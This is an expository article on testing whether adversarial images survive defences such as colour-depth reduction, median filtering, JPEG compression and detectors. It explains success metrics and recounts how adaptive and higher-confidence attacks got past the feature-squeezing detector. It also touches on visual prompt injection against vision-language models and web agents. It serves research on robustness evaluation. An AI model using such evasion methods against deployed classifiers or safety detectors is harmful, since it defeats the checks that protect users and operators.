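# Testing whether adversarial images survive standard defences

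## What it means for an adversarial image to survive a defence

An adversarial image is one that someone has altered so that a machine-learning model misreads it, while a person still sees the original content. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reproduces the best-known case. The classifier GoogLeNet correctly labelled a photograph as a panda, but labelled the same photograph with a faint layer of noise added as a gibbon, with high confidence.

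The attacker makes that noise by working out which direction of change in each pixel raises the model's error, then shifting the pixel slightly that way. Since the effect depends on many small, exact values, an obvious defence is to disturb them before the image reaches the model, for example by JPEG compression, blurring or denoising. Researchers who propose a new kind of adversarial image now usually run their images through a few such filters and report how many still fool the model. Researchers who propose a filter run much the same experiment, hoping to find that few adversarial images still work.

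The experiment is easy to run, but its results are easy to misread. Papers calculate survival rates from different totals, some don't report how the filter affects ordinary images, and a result about one batch of images is often mistaken for a result about the filter itself.

### What the attacker may change

An attacker alters a clean image $x$, whose true label is $y$, to produce an image $x'$, and the model $f$ gives it the label $f(x')$. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) define an untargeted attack as one that achieves $f(x') \neq y$, such as making the model label a cat as anything except a cat. A targeted attack has to achieve $f(x') = t$ for a label $t$ that the attacker chose beforehand, such as "fire engine" for the cat.

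An untargeted attack can be much easier than a targeted one. ImageNet, the photo collection used in many of these tests, has 1,000 classes, some of them very similar, so an untargeted attack can succeed just by getting a German shepherd classified as a Doberman. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) used targeted attacks on ImageNet for that reason. Resistance to untargeted attacks is therefore harder for a defender to show than resistance to targeted ones.

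Most studies also cap the size of the change. A bounded perturbation satisfies $\|x'-x\|_p \le \varepsilon$ for some norm $p$ and budget $\varepsilon$. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so under a cap of 8/255 a colour value of 100 on the usual 0–255 scale can end up anywhere from 92 to 108. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), so the attacker can spread the change across the image or concentrate it in one spot. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, sets budgets of 8/255 for L-infinity and 0.5 for L2 on the small images of the CIFAR-10 dataset. An L2 change of 0.5 can move all 3,072 colour values in such an image by about 2.3 steps out of 255 each, or move a single value by half its range.

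An unrestricted edit has no small pixel bound. Repainting a red car blue changes thousands of pixels by a lot, but the car is still obviously a car. The same is true when a generative model redraws the background. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues concede that norm bounds match real threats poorly, but defend these bounds as a minimum test. Their reasoning is that a model that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones, although it may also fail against realistic changes after withstanding the small ones.

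### Filters, proofs and detectors

An input transformation changes the image before it reaches the model and leaves the model unchanged. If $g$ is the filter, the system's answer becomes $f(g(x'))$. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, tested several such filters, including JPEG compression at quality 75 and a reduction of colour depth to 3 bits, which leaves eight levels per channel instead of 256. The filter is meant to remove the perturbation and keep the meaning, which is roughly how *Medusa* (2025), an attack on medical question-answering systems, describes the aim. Whether a given filter does keep the meaning has to be measured separately.

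A certified defence comes with a proof that, for a particular image, no change within a stated distance can alter the prediction. The usual method for image classifiers is randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of the image and takes the most common answer. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists certified methods among the most promising responses to adversarial images and notes that smoothing reduces accuracy. The proof holds for one norm and one radius, so a certificate for L2 changes shorter than 0.5 gives no guarantee about the repainted car.

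A detector flags suspicious images and refuses them rather than trying to repair them. One recent example is ScaleGuard, from *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026), a study of images whose apparent content changes when software shrinks them. (A VLM, or vision-language model, takes an image and text and answers in text.) ScaleGuard compares a 512-pixel view of the image with nine smaller versions, made at three sizes with three resampling methods. To beat a detector, an attacker must both fool the model and get past the check. The harm to the defender is measured by the number of clean images the detector rejects. Carlini and colleagues ask for a curve rather than a single number, because a stricter threshold catches more attacks but also rejects more clean images.

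### The four conditions

Every defence test needs the same images under four conditions.

| | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean image** | Does the model know this image at all? | Does the defence cause errors by itself? |
| **Adversarial image** | Did the attack work in the first place? | Does it still work? |

Attack papers often report only the bottom row. They most often omit the top right cell, the clean control. Without it, readers can't tell whether the attack survived or the filter damaged the image enough to cause the error by itself.

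Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) reported an early full set of four in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. They printed clean and adversarial images on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone and fed the cropped photos back to a classifier. The camera acts as an input transformation, though nobody meant it as a defence. In one version of the experiment, they started only from images that the model labelled correctly when clean and wrongly, with at least 80% confidence, when adversarial.

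They made some of these adversarial images in a single large step that raised the model's error, moving pixel values by up to 16 out of 255. The model labelled only 5.1% of these correctly after they were printed and photographed. Nearly all of them seem to have survived, but photography also caused errors on clean images. The model labelled only 81.8% of those correctly, having got all of them right before. They made other images in many small steps towards the label the model rated least likely. After photography, the model labelled 87.5% of those correctly, along with 95.8% of their clean counterparts. These finer changes were much more damaging than the single-step ones in the digital images, but printing and photographing undid them much more often.

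### Robust accuracy, ASR and retention

Let $f_D$ be the model with its defence in place, so that $f_D(x) = f(g(x))$ for a filter, and number the $N$ test images with $i$. Robust accuracy is the share of adversarial images that the defended model still labels correctly:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{\#\{i : f_D(x'_i) = y_i\}}{N}$$

Under the strict definition from Croce and colleagues, an image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every permitted change. Nobody can check every change for a large network, so researchers run an attack and count the images the model still classifies correctly. This count is an upper bound on the true figure, since a better attack might lower it, while a certificate gives a lower bound.

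Attack success rate (ASR) looks at the same outcomes from the attacker's side. It needs a set $E$ of images that count and a rule for success:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\#\{i \in E : \text{the attack succeeds on } i\}}{|E|}$$

Papers differ in which cases they count. Guo and colleagues count every image whose prediction changed, even if the original prediction was wrong. *MissClick* (Ran and Zhao, 2026), which attacks models that read a screenshot and output where to click, counts only the tasks that the model completed correctly on the clean screenshot.

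Retention isolates survival. Take the set $A$ of images that the undefended model labels correctly when clean and wrongly when adversarial, and ask how many of them remain wrong behind the defence:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{\#\{i \in A : f_D(x'_i) \neq y_i\}}{|A|}$$

For a targeted attack, the condition becomes $f(x'_i) = t_i$ without the defence and $f_D(x'_i) = t_i$ with it. Kurakin and colleagues reported one minus retention, which they called the "destruction rate", and *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (2018) later ranked defences by it.

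Measuring retention requires a record for each image, because averages can hide many changes in individual results. When Kurakin and colleagues chose images at random instead of preselecting them, accuracy on the single-step adversarial images was 36.3% before photography and 36.4% after. Yet after photography, the model correctly classified 12.5% of the images that had fooled it and misclassified a similar number that it had previously got right.

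The last formula is the clean control. With $C$ for the images that the undefended model labels correctly when clean:

$$\text{clean error from the defence} = \frac{\#\{i \in C : f_D(x_i) \neq y_i\}}{|C|}$$

### A worked example

For example, an undefended model might correctly label 800 of 1,000 clean images, and an untargeted attack might fool it on 700 of those 800. If the experimenter then passes the 700 adversarial images through a filter and the model still gets 350 of them wrong, retention is 350 out of 700, or 50%.

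Now pass the clean versions through the same filter. Suppose the model mislabels the clean versions of 40 of the 350 survivors. Those 40 would have been wrong with or without an attack, so they are no evidence that anything survived. They have to come out of the numerator and the denominator together, which leaves 310 out of 660, or 47%. (This assumes that the filter broke none of the clean versions of the 350 rescued images. If it did, those come out of the denominator too.)

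The other measures give different percentages for the same experiment. We can calculate them by assuming that the model stays right on the 100 images where the attack failed and stays wrong on the 200 it mislabelled before the attack.

| Measure | Count | Value |
|---|---|---|
| ASR without the filter | 700 of 800 | 87.5% |
| ASR with the filter | 350 of 800 | 43.8% |
| Robust accuracy with the filter | 450 of 1,000 | 45% |
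| Retention | 350 of 700 | 50% |
| Retention, filter's own errors left out | 310 of 660 | 47% |

None of these is wrong, but a paper that reports 43.8% and a paper that reports 50% may have found exactly the same thing.

The correction was small in this example because the filter was gentle. If the filter had also caused the model to misclassify the clean versions of 200 survivors, the corrected figure would have been 150 out of 500, or 30%. The correction also matters more when few images survive. For the single-step images in the photo experiment, even the least favourable assumption about which clean photos failed lowers retention only from 94.9% to about 94%. For the many-step images, the same assumption lowers it from 12.5% to just under 9%, so up to a third of the apparent survivors may be misclassified because of the filter alone.

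Published tables rarely allow the correction to be exact. Ran and Zhao included the clean control, applying JPEG compression to both clean and adversarial screenshots. On the model OS-Atlas, compression cut untargeted ASR from 75.07% to 19.61%, or about 210 of the 1,071 tasks that the model had completed correctly. It also cut clean accuracy from 84.20% to 79.25%, a net loss of 63 tasks without any attack. Some of those 63 are presumably among the 210, but we can't tell how many from the published averages. On their other model, UGround, the net clean loss was about 10 tasks, compared with 189 attacks that still succeeded, so any correction would be small.

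This problem affects targeted success less. A model that fails because of the filter alone will rarely click inside the target box by chance, since half of the target boxes covered less than 0.8% of the screen. Under JPEG compression, targeted ASR on OS-Atlas fell from 44.86% to 4.55%.

### Static and adaptive tests

All the experiments described so far are static tests: the attacker made the images without regard to the filter, and the experimenter applied the filter afterwards. In an adaptive test the attacker knows about the defence and optimises against it. For a filter $g$ and a loss $L$ that measures how wrong the model is, the static attacker looks for a change $\delta$ within the budget that maximises

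$$L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

while the adaptive attacker maximises

$$L\big(f(g(x+\delta)),\, y\big).$$

The only difference is the $g$. It means that the search throws away any change that the filter would erase and keeps looking for one that gets through. (Some filters have no usable gradient to search along, and attackers then substitute an approximate one.)

Knowing the defence is separate from knowing the model. A white-box attacker knows the model's weights, while a black-box attacker can at most send it queries. Ran and Zhao had full access to the weights of the models they attacked, but their JPEG test was still static because the optimisation did not account for compression. Guo and colleagues call this combination a grey-box setting.

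A table of static results shows whether particular images survive a particular filter. This is useful in practice. For example, a website that recompresses every upload will weaken an attack that JPEG destroys, as long as the attacker does not adapt. Whether the filter is a secure defence is a separate question, because it depends on every image an attacker could have made within the budget. A static test samples only a few of those images, in a way that favours the filter.

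An adaptive attacker can always submit the static image, so the best adaptive attack does at least as well as the static one. High static success is therefore enough to show that a defence is weak, without an adaptive test. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports a mean ASR of 0.688 across six standard filters and six commercial models, so those filters, at those settings, give poor protection. Low static success does not establish robustness, because an attack optimised through the filter may still succeed. Ran and Zhao make this point about the collapse they report under JPEG and blur.

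Carlini and colleagues make a stronger claim, that resistance to non-adaptive attacks is "necessary but not sufficient" and that an evaluation that stops there is of very little use. Earlier results supported this. Athalye and colleagues examined nine uncertified defences from a single 2018 conference, all presented as secure against attackers with full knowledge. Seven worked mainly by making gradients useless to the attacker, and new attacks defeated six of those completely and the other partly.

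*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) found the same reversal when it tested randomised smoothing against perturbations that distort how confident a model appears to be. Smoothing seemed to work against perturbations carried over from elsewhere. When the attacker optimised against the smoothed system, smoothing failed in every combination of model and setting that the researchers tried, though they did not run this attack on all four of their models.

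An evaluation described as adaptive does not guarantee that a defence works either. Tramèr and colleagues got around all thirteen published defences they tested, though nearly all had come with some adaptive evaluation. The original researchers had often reused an attack built for an earlier defence without changing it to fit the new one. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate this work, because each defence needs its own attack. Croce and colleagues therefore exclude from their leaderboard any classifier that randomises its answer, runs an optimisation loop on the input or has zero gradients, as happens when the system rounds pixel values. Many common filters have at least one of these properties, so no standard robust accuracy figure exists for them.

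### When the model answers in sentences

The formulas above assume a label that either matches or does not. A vision-language model may describe the same photograph as "a dog on a beach" one time and "a puppy playing in the sand" the next, and the second answer should not count as an error. Tests on such models replace the label match with a semantic similarity score, which measures how close two texts are in meaning. The score comes from text embeddings or from another language model acting as judge. *Forbid Your Attention* (2026), for example, used GPT-4o to rate similarity from 0 to 1.

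ASR then depends on a chosen cut-off. The ScaleGuard experiments used a judge with three score levels and counted both 0.5 and 1 as a sign that the attacker's content had come through. Counting only scores of 1 could have produced a lower ASR from the same answers, with and without the defence. The clean control still applies in a slightly different form. The tester filters the clean image, collects the model's description, and checks how far the wording has drifted with no attack present.

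## Feature squeezing against eleven attacks

*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) tested two filters that need little computation. One reduces the number of colours in an image, and the other applies a median blur. The researchers, at the University of Virginia, also built a detector out of such filters. A security conference published the work in February 2018, but another group had already beaten an early version of the detector by then. Researchers have since abandoned feature squeezing as a defence, but they still routinely run adversarial images through the two filters in attack papers.

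Feature squeezing assumes that images carry far more detail than a classifier needs. A standard colour pixel can take about 16 million values, yet people easily recognise most things in black and white. An attacker can hide a perturbation in the spare detail. Xu and colleagues therefore "squeeze" the image, mapping many slightly different images onto one simpler image. If a photograph and its adversarial version become the same image, the classifier gives both the same label.

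### Fewer colours

To reduce an image from the usual 8 bits per colour channel to $i$ bits, Xu and colleagues take each value $x$ on a scale from 0 to 1 and compute

$$\frac{\operatorname{round}\big(x\,(2^i-1)\big)}{2^i-1}.$$

At 4 bits, $2^i-1$ is 15, so 16 levels remain, spaced 17 apart on the usual 0–255 scale. A pixel of 120 becomes 119, the nearest multiple of 17. If an attacker raises the pixel by 4, to 124, it still becomes 119, so the filter removes the change. If the attacker raises it by 8, to 128, it becomes 136, so the filter turns a change of 8 into a change of 17.

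Whether a change disappears therefore depends on the pixel's starting value. If the starting values are spread evenly across the scale, a rise of 8 crosses a rounding boundary in 8 out of 17 pixels, and each of those pixels jumps by 17, so the average change across the image is still 8. The filter concentrates the perturbation into fewer, larger jumps without reducing its average size. This may well ruin an attack that depends on an exact pattern, but it isn't guaranteed to.

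The filter works much better on black-and-white images. Almost all pixels in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, are near 0 or 1. At 1 bit, the formula rounds everything below 0.5 to black and everything above it to white. If an attacker raises a pixel from 0.1 to 0.4, a very large change by the standards of photographs, the filter still returns it to black.

### The median filter

A median filter slides a small window over the image and replaces each pixel with the median of the values in the window. Suppose a 3×3 patch of sky has eight values near 100 and a middle pixel that an attacker has set to 255. The filter sorts the nine values and picks the fifth, so the middle pixel goes back to about 100. Averaging the nine would give about 117 and would spread some of the brightness to the neighbours. The attacker has to change at least five of the nine pixels to get a bright value past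 the median filter here.

This makes the median filter well suited to attacks that change a few pixels by a large amount. Researchers describe these attacks with the L0 norm, which counts the altered pixels regardless of how much each one changed. Reducing the colour depth does little against them, because a pixel changed from black to white stays white at any bit depth. The median filter is less effective against a faint change to every pixel, because the neighbouring pixels have changed too.

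Xu and colleagues got their best results on colour photographs with a 2×2 window. Four values have no single middle value, so they used the larger of the middle two.

### Accuracy with each filter

The experiments used three classifiers: a seven-layer network for MNIST, a DenseNet for the small colour photos of CIFAR-10, and a MobileNet for ImageNet. For each dataset, the attacks targeted the first 100 test images that the model labelled correctly. The attacker had full access to the model but knew nothing about the filters, so these were static tests.

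Three of the attack methods were untargeted. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step, and its images survived best when Kurakin and colleagues printed and photographed them. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many smaller steps of the same kind, and DeepFool searches for the smallest change that moves an image out of the correct class. The other four methods were targeted. JSMA changes a few influential pixels by a large amount, while three attacks by Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest change that works, measured by the L-infinity, L2 or L0 norm. Xu and colleagues ran each targeted method twice, once aiming for the next class in the list and once for the class the model rated least likely, for a total of eleven attacks.

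The researchers ran all eleven attacks only on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, they left out DeepFool because it produced images that people couldn't recognise. On ImageNet, they left out the two JSMA attacks because JSMA needed more than the 64 GB of memory in their machine.

| Dataset | Filter | Accuracy on adversarial images | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MNIST** (10 attacks) | None | 13.00% | 99.43% |
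| | 1-bit colour | 62.70% | 99.33% |
| | Median 2×2 | 48.10% | 99.28% |
| | Median 3×3 | 55.30% | 98.95% |
| **CIFAR-10** (11 attacks) | None | 2.27% | 94.84% |
| | 5-bit colour | 20.55% | 94.55% |
| | 4-bit colour | 44.82% | 93.11% |
| | Median 2×2 | 77.27% | 89.29% |
| **ImageNet** (9 attacks) | None | 2.78% | 69.70% |
| | 5-bit colour | 30.56% | 69.40% |
| | 4-bit colour | 52.11% | 68.00% |
| | Median 2×2 | 68.11% | 65.40% |
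| | Median 3×3 | 67.22% | 62.10% |

(They also tried a non-local means filter, which averages similar patches from different parts of the image.)

The conference slides for *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2018) show accuracy on adversarial ImageNet images rising from 2.78% to 52.11% with 4-bit colour and to 68.11% with the 2×2 median filter. The paper gives the same figures, as averages over nine sets of 100 adversarial images. The slide on colour depth lists JSMA among the attacks, but the ImageNet average does not include it.

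These averages depend heavily on the mix of attacks, because accuracy varied widely between them. Six of the nine sets came from Carlini and Wagner's attacks, and on those six the model with 4-bit colour labelled 69% of the images correctly, compared with 5% of the FGSM images and 4% of the BIM images. With the 2×2 median filter, it labelled 82% correctly on the six Carlini–Wagner sets, 22% on FGSM and 28% on BIM.

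In the ImageNet rows, the model with the median filter is also more accurate on adversarial images than on clean ones. Every adversarial image started from a photograph that the model had labelled correctly, while the clean column includes photographs that it already got wrong, so the higher accuracy doesn't mean that attacked images are easier to recognise.

The paper does not report retention, but its counts narrow it to a small range. Of the 900 adversarial ImageNet images, 875 fooled the unfiltered model. With 4-bit colour, the model got 431 of the 900 wrong, and at most 25 of those had failed to fool the unfiltered model. Retention is therefore between 46% and 49%. For the 2×2 median filter, it is between 30% and 33%. Both ranges include errors that the filter alone caused.

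*Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017), a follow-up note, shows how much those errors can matter. It tests the 2×2 median filter against Carlini and Wagner's attacks on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10. On a weaker CIFAR-10 model than the one above, the filter raised accuracy on adversarial images from 0% to between 66% and 71%. Nearly all of the remaining errors, around 30% of the images, could be ordinary mistakes rather than attacks that survived the filter, because the same model with the same filter got 27% of the clean images wrong (22% without the filter). In the targeted attacks, the share of images that the model gave the attacker's chosen label fell from 100% to less than 4%, which supports this reading.

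### Why the simplest attacks survived

FGSM and BIM did best against the filters on ImageNet, which is strange because they needed the least computation of the attacks on the list. Xu and colleagues suspected that these attacks make larger changes, which squeezing handles less well. Their measurements support this for FGSM, whose changes on ImageNet had an average L2 length of 3.0, a higher average than for any attack except the L0 ones.

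The explanation doesn't fit BIM. Its changes were at most about 1 step out of 255 per pixel, the smallest of any attack in the test. Their L2 length was 1.4, compared with an average of 1.9 for Carlini and Wagner's L-infinity attack aimed at the least likely class. Yet reducing colour to 4 bits restored the correct label on 79% of those Carlini–Wagner images and only 4% of the BIM images.

The model's confidence in the wrong answer may better explain why BIM survived. BIM keeps altering the image after the label has flipped, and it left the ImageNet model 99.7% confident on average. Carlini and Wagner's attacks are designed to change the image as little as possible, so they tend to stop soon after the label flips, and a small disturbance can undo them. Xu and colleagues suggest something similar in the follow-up note, where they attribute the filter's success partly to how little the attacks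 change the image. Confidence can't be the full explanation, though, because FGSM left the model only 64% confident and survived just as well.

On MNIST the 1-bit filter did much better against both methods, with 92% accuracy on FGSM images and 87% on BIM images. Xu and colleagues also combined the filter with adversarial training, in which the model trains on both adversarial and clean images. When they attacked MNIST digits with changes of up to 0.4 on the 0–1 scale, adversarial training alone scored 14.84%, the filter alone 87.60% and the two together 94.21%. That result probably depends more on MNIST than on the method, because rounding at 0.5 removes a change of 0.4 from any pixel that started close to black or white.

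### Turning the filters into a detector

Xu and colleagues did not recommend using a filter by itself. In their example, an attacker who knows about the 1-bit filter submits an image in which every pixel is either 0.49 or 0.51. A person sees plain grey, but after filtering, the classifier receives whatever black-and-white picture the attacker has drawn.

Their actual proposal was to classify the image both with and without squeezing and compare the answers. Let $p(x)$ be the list of probabilities that the model assigns to the classes, and let $g_1, g_2, \ldots$ be the filters. The detector computes

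$$s(x) = \max_k \lVert p(x) - p(g_k(x)) \rVert_1$$

and rejects the image if $s(x)$ exceeds a threshold. The L1 distance here is the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists, so it runs from 0, when the lists agree, to 2, when the model is certain of a different class each time. For example, if the model rates an image 90% truck and 10% aeroplane, but rates the squeezed version 20% truck and 80% aeroplane, the distance is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4.

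The detector takes the largest distance because different filters catch different attacks, and the defender doesn't know which attack to expect. The drawback is that the harshest filter also sets the score for clean images.

Xu and colleagues chose the threshold using only clean images, picking a value that no more than 5% of them exceeded. They then measured the result on images they had held back.

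| Dataset | Filters in the detector | Threshold | Successful attacks detected | Clean images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1-bit colour, median 2×2 | 0.0029 | 98.15% | 3.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5-bit colour, median 2×2, non-local means | 1.1402 | 84.53% | 4.93% |
| ImageNet | 5-bit colour, median 2×2, non-local means | 1.2128 | 85.94% | 8.33% |

The paper gives a false positive rate of around 5%, which is about right for two of the datasets but too low for ImageNet. The reported detection rates may also be slightly too high, because the researchers tried several combinations of filters and reported the one that detected the most adversarial images.

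The detector was again weak against FGSM, catching 43% of the successful FGSM images on ImageNet and 21% on CIFAR-10. It caught at least 91% of the images from every Carlini–Wagner attack on both datasets. An FGSM image took 0.02 seconds to make, while the slowest Carlini–Wagner attack took more than 16 minutes per image on ImageNet.

A false positive rate of 5% is also high for many uses. A service that receives 10,000 ordinary photos a day would reject about 500 of them. Xu and colleagues set stricter limits when they compared their method with MagNet, a rival detector that uses a trained neural network as its filter. With false positives held to 0.40% on MNIST, feature squeezing caught 79% of successful attacks and MagNet caught 96%. On CIFAR-10, with a false positive rate of 1.28%, feature squeezing caught 62% and MagNet caught 50%.

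### Attacks that take the defence into account

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether combining several weak defences makes a strong one, and used an early version of feature squeezing as a test case. Their attacker knew the model, the filters and the detector. They took 100 random test images from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, dropped any the model misclassified, and looked for the smallest untargeted change that would beat each filter alone and then the detector.

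Colour reduction makes this kind of search harder because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value unchanged, so there is no gradient to follow. He and colleagues explain in their conference slides that they got around this by searching on a version of the system without the rounding and testing each candidate on the complete system. They also restarted the search several times from random points. They needed no such workaround for the median filter.

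The attack succeeded on every image in all the conditions below. What differed was the average L2 length of the change it needed:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Colour reduction alone | 3.86 (1 bit) | 0.945 (3 bits) |
| Median 2×2 alone | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Detector with both filters | 4.76 | 0.601 |

This nearly reverses the ranking from the static tests on CIFAR-10, where the median filter was much the better of the two. But the filter did not increase the change an informed attacker needed to make to an image. Larger windows were no better. On MNIST, a 5×5 median filter more than halved the required change, to 0.612. Colour reduction did increase the required change, though on MNIST only at the coarsest settings. With 3 bits or more, the change was about the same as with no filter.

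On CIFAR-10 the detector was 36% easier to beat than colour reduction alone. He and colleagues attribute this to the way the detector combines its parts, since an attacker doesn't have to fool the strongest filter completely, but only has to keep the predictions close enough to stay under the threshold. On the detector's scale, where a higher score is more suspicious, the adversarial images averaged 0.168 and the clean originals 0.225.

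Xu and colleagues responded in the conference version of their paper, using He and colleagues' code. They noted that the earlier attack had faced a threshold of 0.3076 on MNIST, about a hundred times looser than their final 0.0029. Against the final detector, and with a different MNIST model, the success rate of untargeted attacks fell to 68%. The rate was 44% for attacks aimed at the next class and 24% for those aimed at the least likely class.

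Xu and colleagues also objected that the attack could change pixels by any amount. The successful untargeted images had an average L2 change of 2.80, and the most altered pixel in each image changed by 0.79 on average, most of the way from black to white. When they clipped all changes to 0.3, a common limit for MNIST, untargeted success dropped to 1% and targeted success to zero.

The objection about visibility is reasonable, but clipping is a weak way to test it. The attack searched for changes without a limit, and cutting them down afterwards will often break them. An attacker who faced a limit of 0.3 would search within it from the start. The response also covers only MNIST, because the team had no version of the non-local means filter that worked with the attack code. On CIFAR-10, He and colleagues needed an average L2 change of only 0.601, or under 3 steps out of 255 if the attacker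 spreads it evenly over the image. A change that small is hard to dismiss as visible, although their detector lacked the third filter and used the older threshold.

Xu and colleagues then tried making the detector unpredictable. The 1-bit filter drew its cut-off from a normal distribution around 0.5 instead of always using 0.5. The success rate of untargeted attacks with no limit on the change fell from 68% to 17%. When the attacker prepared for three cut-offs at once (0.4, 0.5 and 0.6), the rate rose to 46.5%, with an average L2 change of 3.63. With the same preparation, attacks targeting the least likely class succeeded 28.5% of the time, slightly above the 24% against the fixed filter, though many of the images had become unrecognisable.

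### The same attacks at higher strength

Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, showed that an attacker could bypass the detector without knowing about it. They used the same models and thresholds as Xu and colleagues and increased the strength of existing attacks.

Carlini and Wagner's attack has a setting for this, called confidence and written $\kappa$. If $Z_j$ is the model's raw score for class $j$ and $t$ is the target, part of the attack's objective is to minimise

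$$\max\Big\{\max_{j\neq t} Z_j(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big\}.$$

This term stops falling once the target's score leads every other class by $\kappa$. A low $\kappa$ therefore allows a narrow lead, which a filter can easily overturn. When $\kappa$ is high, the wrong class can lose some of its lead to the filter and still score highest. The model then gives much the same wrong answer with and without squeezing, which leaves the detector little difference to flag.

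Xu and colleagues had used a $\kappa$ of 10. Sharma and Chen started there and went up, using both the original attack and EAD, a variant that also penalises the sum of all the pixel changes. For untargeted EAD the results against the full detector were:

| Dataset | $\kappa$ | Success | Average L2 change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 24% | 2.29 |
| | 20 | 80% | 2.77 |
| | 30 | 95% | 3.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 46% | 0.38 |
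| | 30 | 78% | 0.88 |
| | 50 | 94% | 1.55 |

The detector already performs poorly on CIFAR-10 at a $\kappa$ of 10. At that setting, the untargeted version of Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack also got past it 32% of the time, while the targeted version never did. Xu and colleagues had run only the targeted versions, so their near-perfect detection rates for these attacks partly reflect the greater difficulty of targeted attacks.

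The MNIST figures also cast doubt on the authors' own adaptive test. An attack that ignored the detector succeeded on 95% of images, while the one designed to evade it had succeeded on 68% against the same threshold. The adaptive attack was evidently weak, and its 68% success rate was well below the true worst case.

Sharma and Chen describe the distortion in their EAD images as minimal. They support this with sample images but did not test it on viewers. The claim seems plausible for untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10, because an L2 change of 1.55 spread evenly over the image shifts each value by about 7 steps out of 255. On MNIST, the most altered pixel moved almost all the way from black to white, although the digits remained legible. The iterative version of FGSM reached 100% untargeted success on both datasets, but on MNIST it needed changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, and Sharma and Chen concede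 that the distortion was obvious. Nobody in this exchange beat the final MNIST detector at the usual limit of 0.3 per pixel.

By the 2018 conference, Xu and colleagues were sceptical of filters as a complete defence. A backup slide in their talk lists the four best defences from a 2017 competition in which attackers knew neither the model nor the defence. The fourth-placed entry combined several models with a 2×2 median filter. The researchers noted under the list that none of the four was robust against an adaptive attacker.

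### The filters in papers from 2025 and 2026

Recent attack papers use the filters but leave out the detector. They reduce finished adversarial images to 4-bit colour or apply a median filter, test JPEG compression and other defences alongside, and count how many images still work. *Medusa* does this with 4-bit colour for its attack on medical systems, and *Latent Danger Zone* (2025) includes colour reduction among five defences on CIFAR-10. A 2026 paper that tests how eight filters affect captions from GPT-4o and GPT-5 cites Xu and colleagues for its filters. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) uses 3-bit colour as a benchmark for its own defence.

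The detector can't be used in its usual form when the model answers in sentences, because its L1 score compares class probabilities and a caption comes without them. As a result, papers now test the filters as defences on their own, which Xu and colleagues advised against, and they test them against attackers who haven't adapted to them.

Colour reduction has turned out to be a weak defence. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) describes a targeted attack on six open vision-language models, with pixel changes of up to 8 out of 255. Reducing the images to 4-bit colour lowered the attack's success rate from 94.7% to 73.9% on BLIP-2, from 73.4% to 44.4% on LLaVA-NeXT, and only from 89.4% to 81.7% on UniDiffuser. Colour reduction had the smallest effect of the four defences tested on every model. JPEG compression at quality 75 cut success on BLIP-2 to 27.4%.

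Attacks survive squeezing even more easily when they can make larger changes. The attack in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* can move each pixel value by up to 16, and 4-bit colour levels are only 17 apart. If pixel values fall evenly across the scale, a change of the full 16 survives rounding in 16 cases out of 17. Average success across six commercial models fell from 85.5% without a filter to 77.8% with 4-bit colour. A 3×3 median filter cut it further, to 60.5%, and nearly halved the success of two other attacks, from 63.8% to 34.3% and from 69.0% to 38.2%.

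## Non-local means denoising

For colour photographs, the feature-squeezing detector included a third filter, non-local means, which averages similar patches of an image. The filter is older than adversarial images. *Non-Local Means Denoising* (Buades, Coll and Morel, 2011) presents it as a way to remove the random noise that camera sensors add to photographs.

Non-local means denoising reduces noise by averaging pixels. If pixels have the same true colour and independent random errors, averaging nine of them cuts the typical error to a third, and averaging 16 cuts it to a quarter. An ordinary blur averages neighbouring pixels, so at the edge of a roof it mixes tiles with sky. Non-local means uses pixels from a wider area and gives more weight to those whose surroundings resemble those of the pixel being denoised, such as other points along the same edge.

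### From patches to weights

For each pixel $p$, the filter works as follows:

1. Take a small patch centred on $p$, for example 3×3 pixels.
2. Take the patch of the same size around every pixel $q$ in a larger search window.
3. Compute $d^2$, the mean squared difference between the two patches.
4. Give $q$ the weight $w(p,q) = e^{-d^2/h^2}$, where $h$ is the filter strength.
5. Replace $p$ with the weighted average of all the $q$ values:

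$$\hat{u}(p) = \frac{\sum_q w(p,q)\,u(q)}{\sum_q w(p,q)}$$

Suppose the window contains three patches, with squared distances of 0, $h^2$ and $4h^2$. Their weights are 1, 0.37 and 0.02, which add up to 1.39, so the normalised weights are 72%, 27% and 1%. If their centre pixels have the values 100, 110 and 120, the filter returns 103, while a plain average would return 110.

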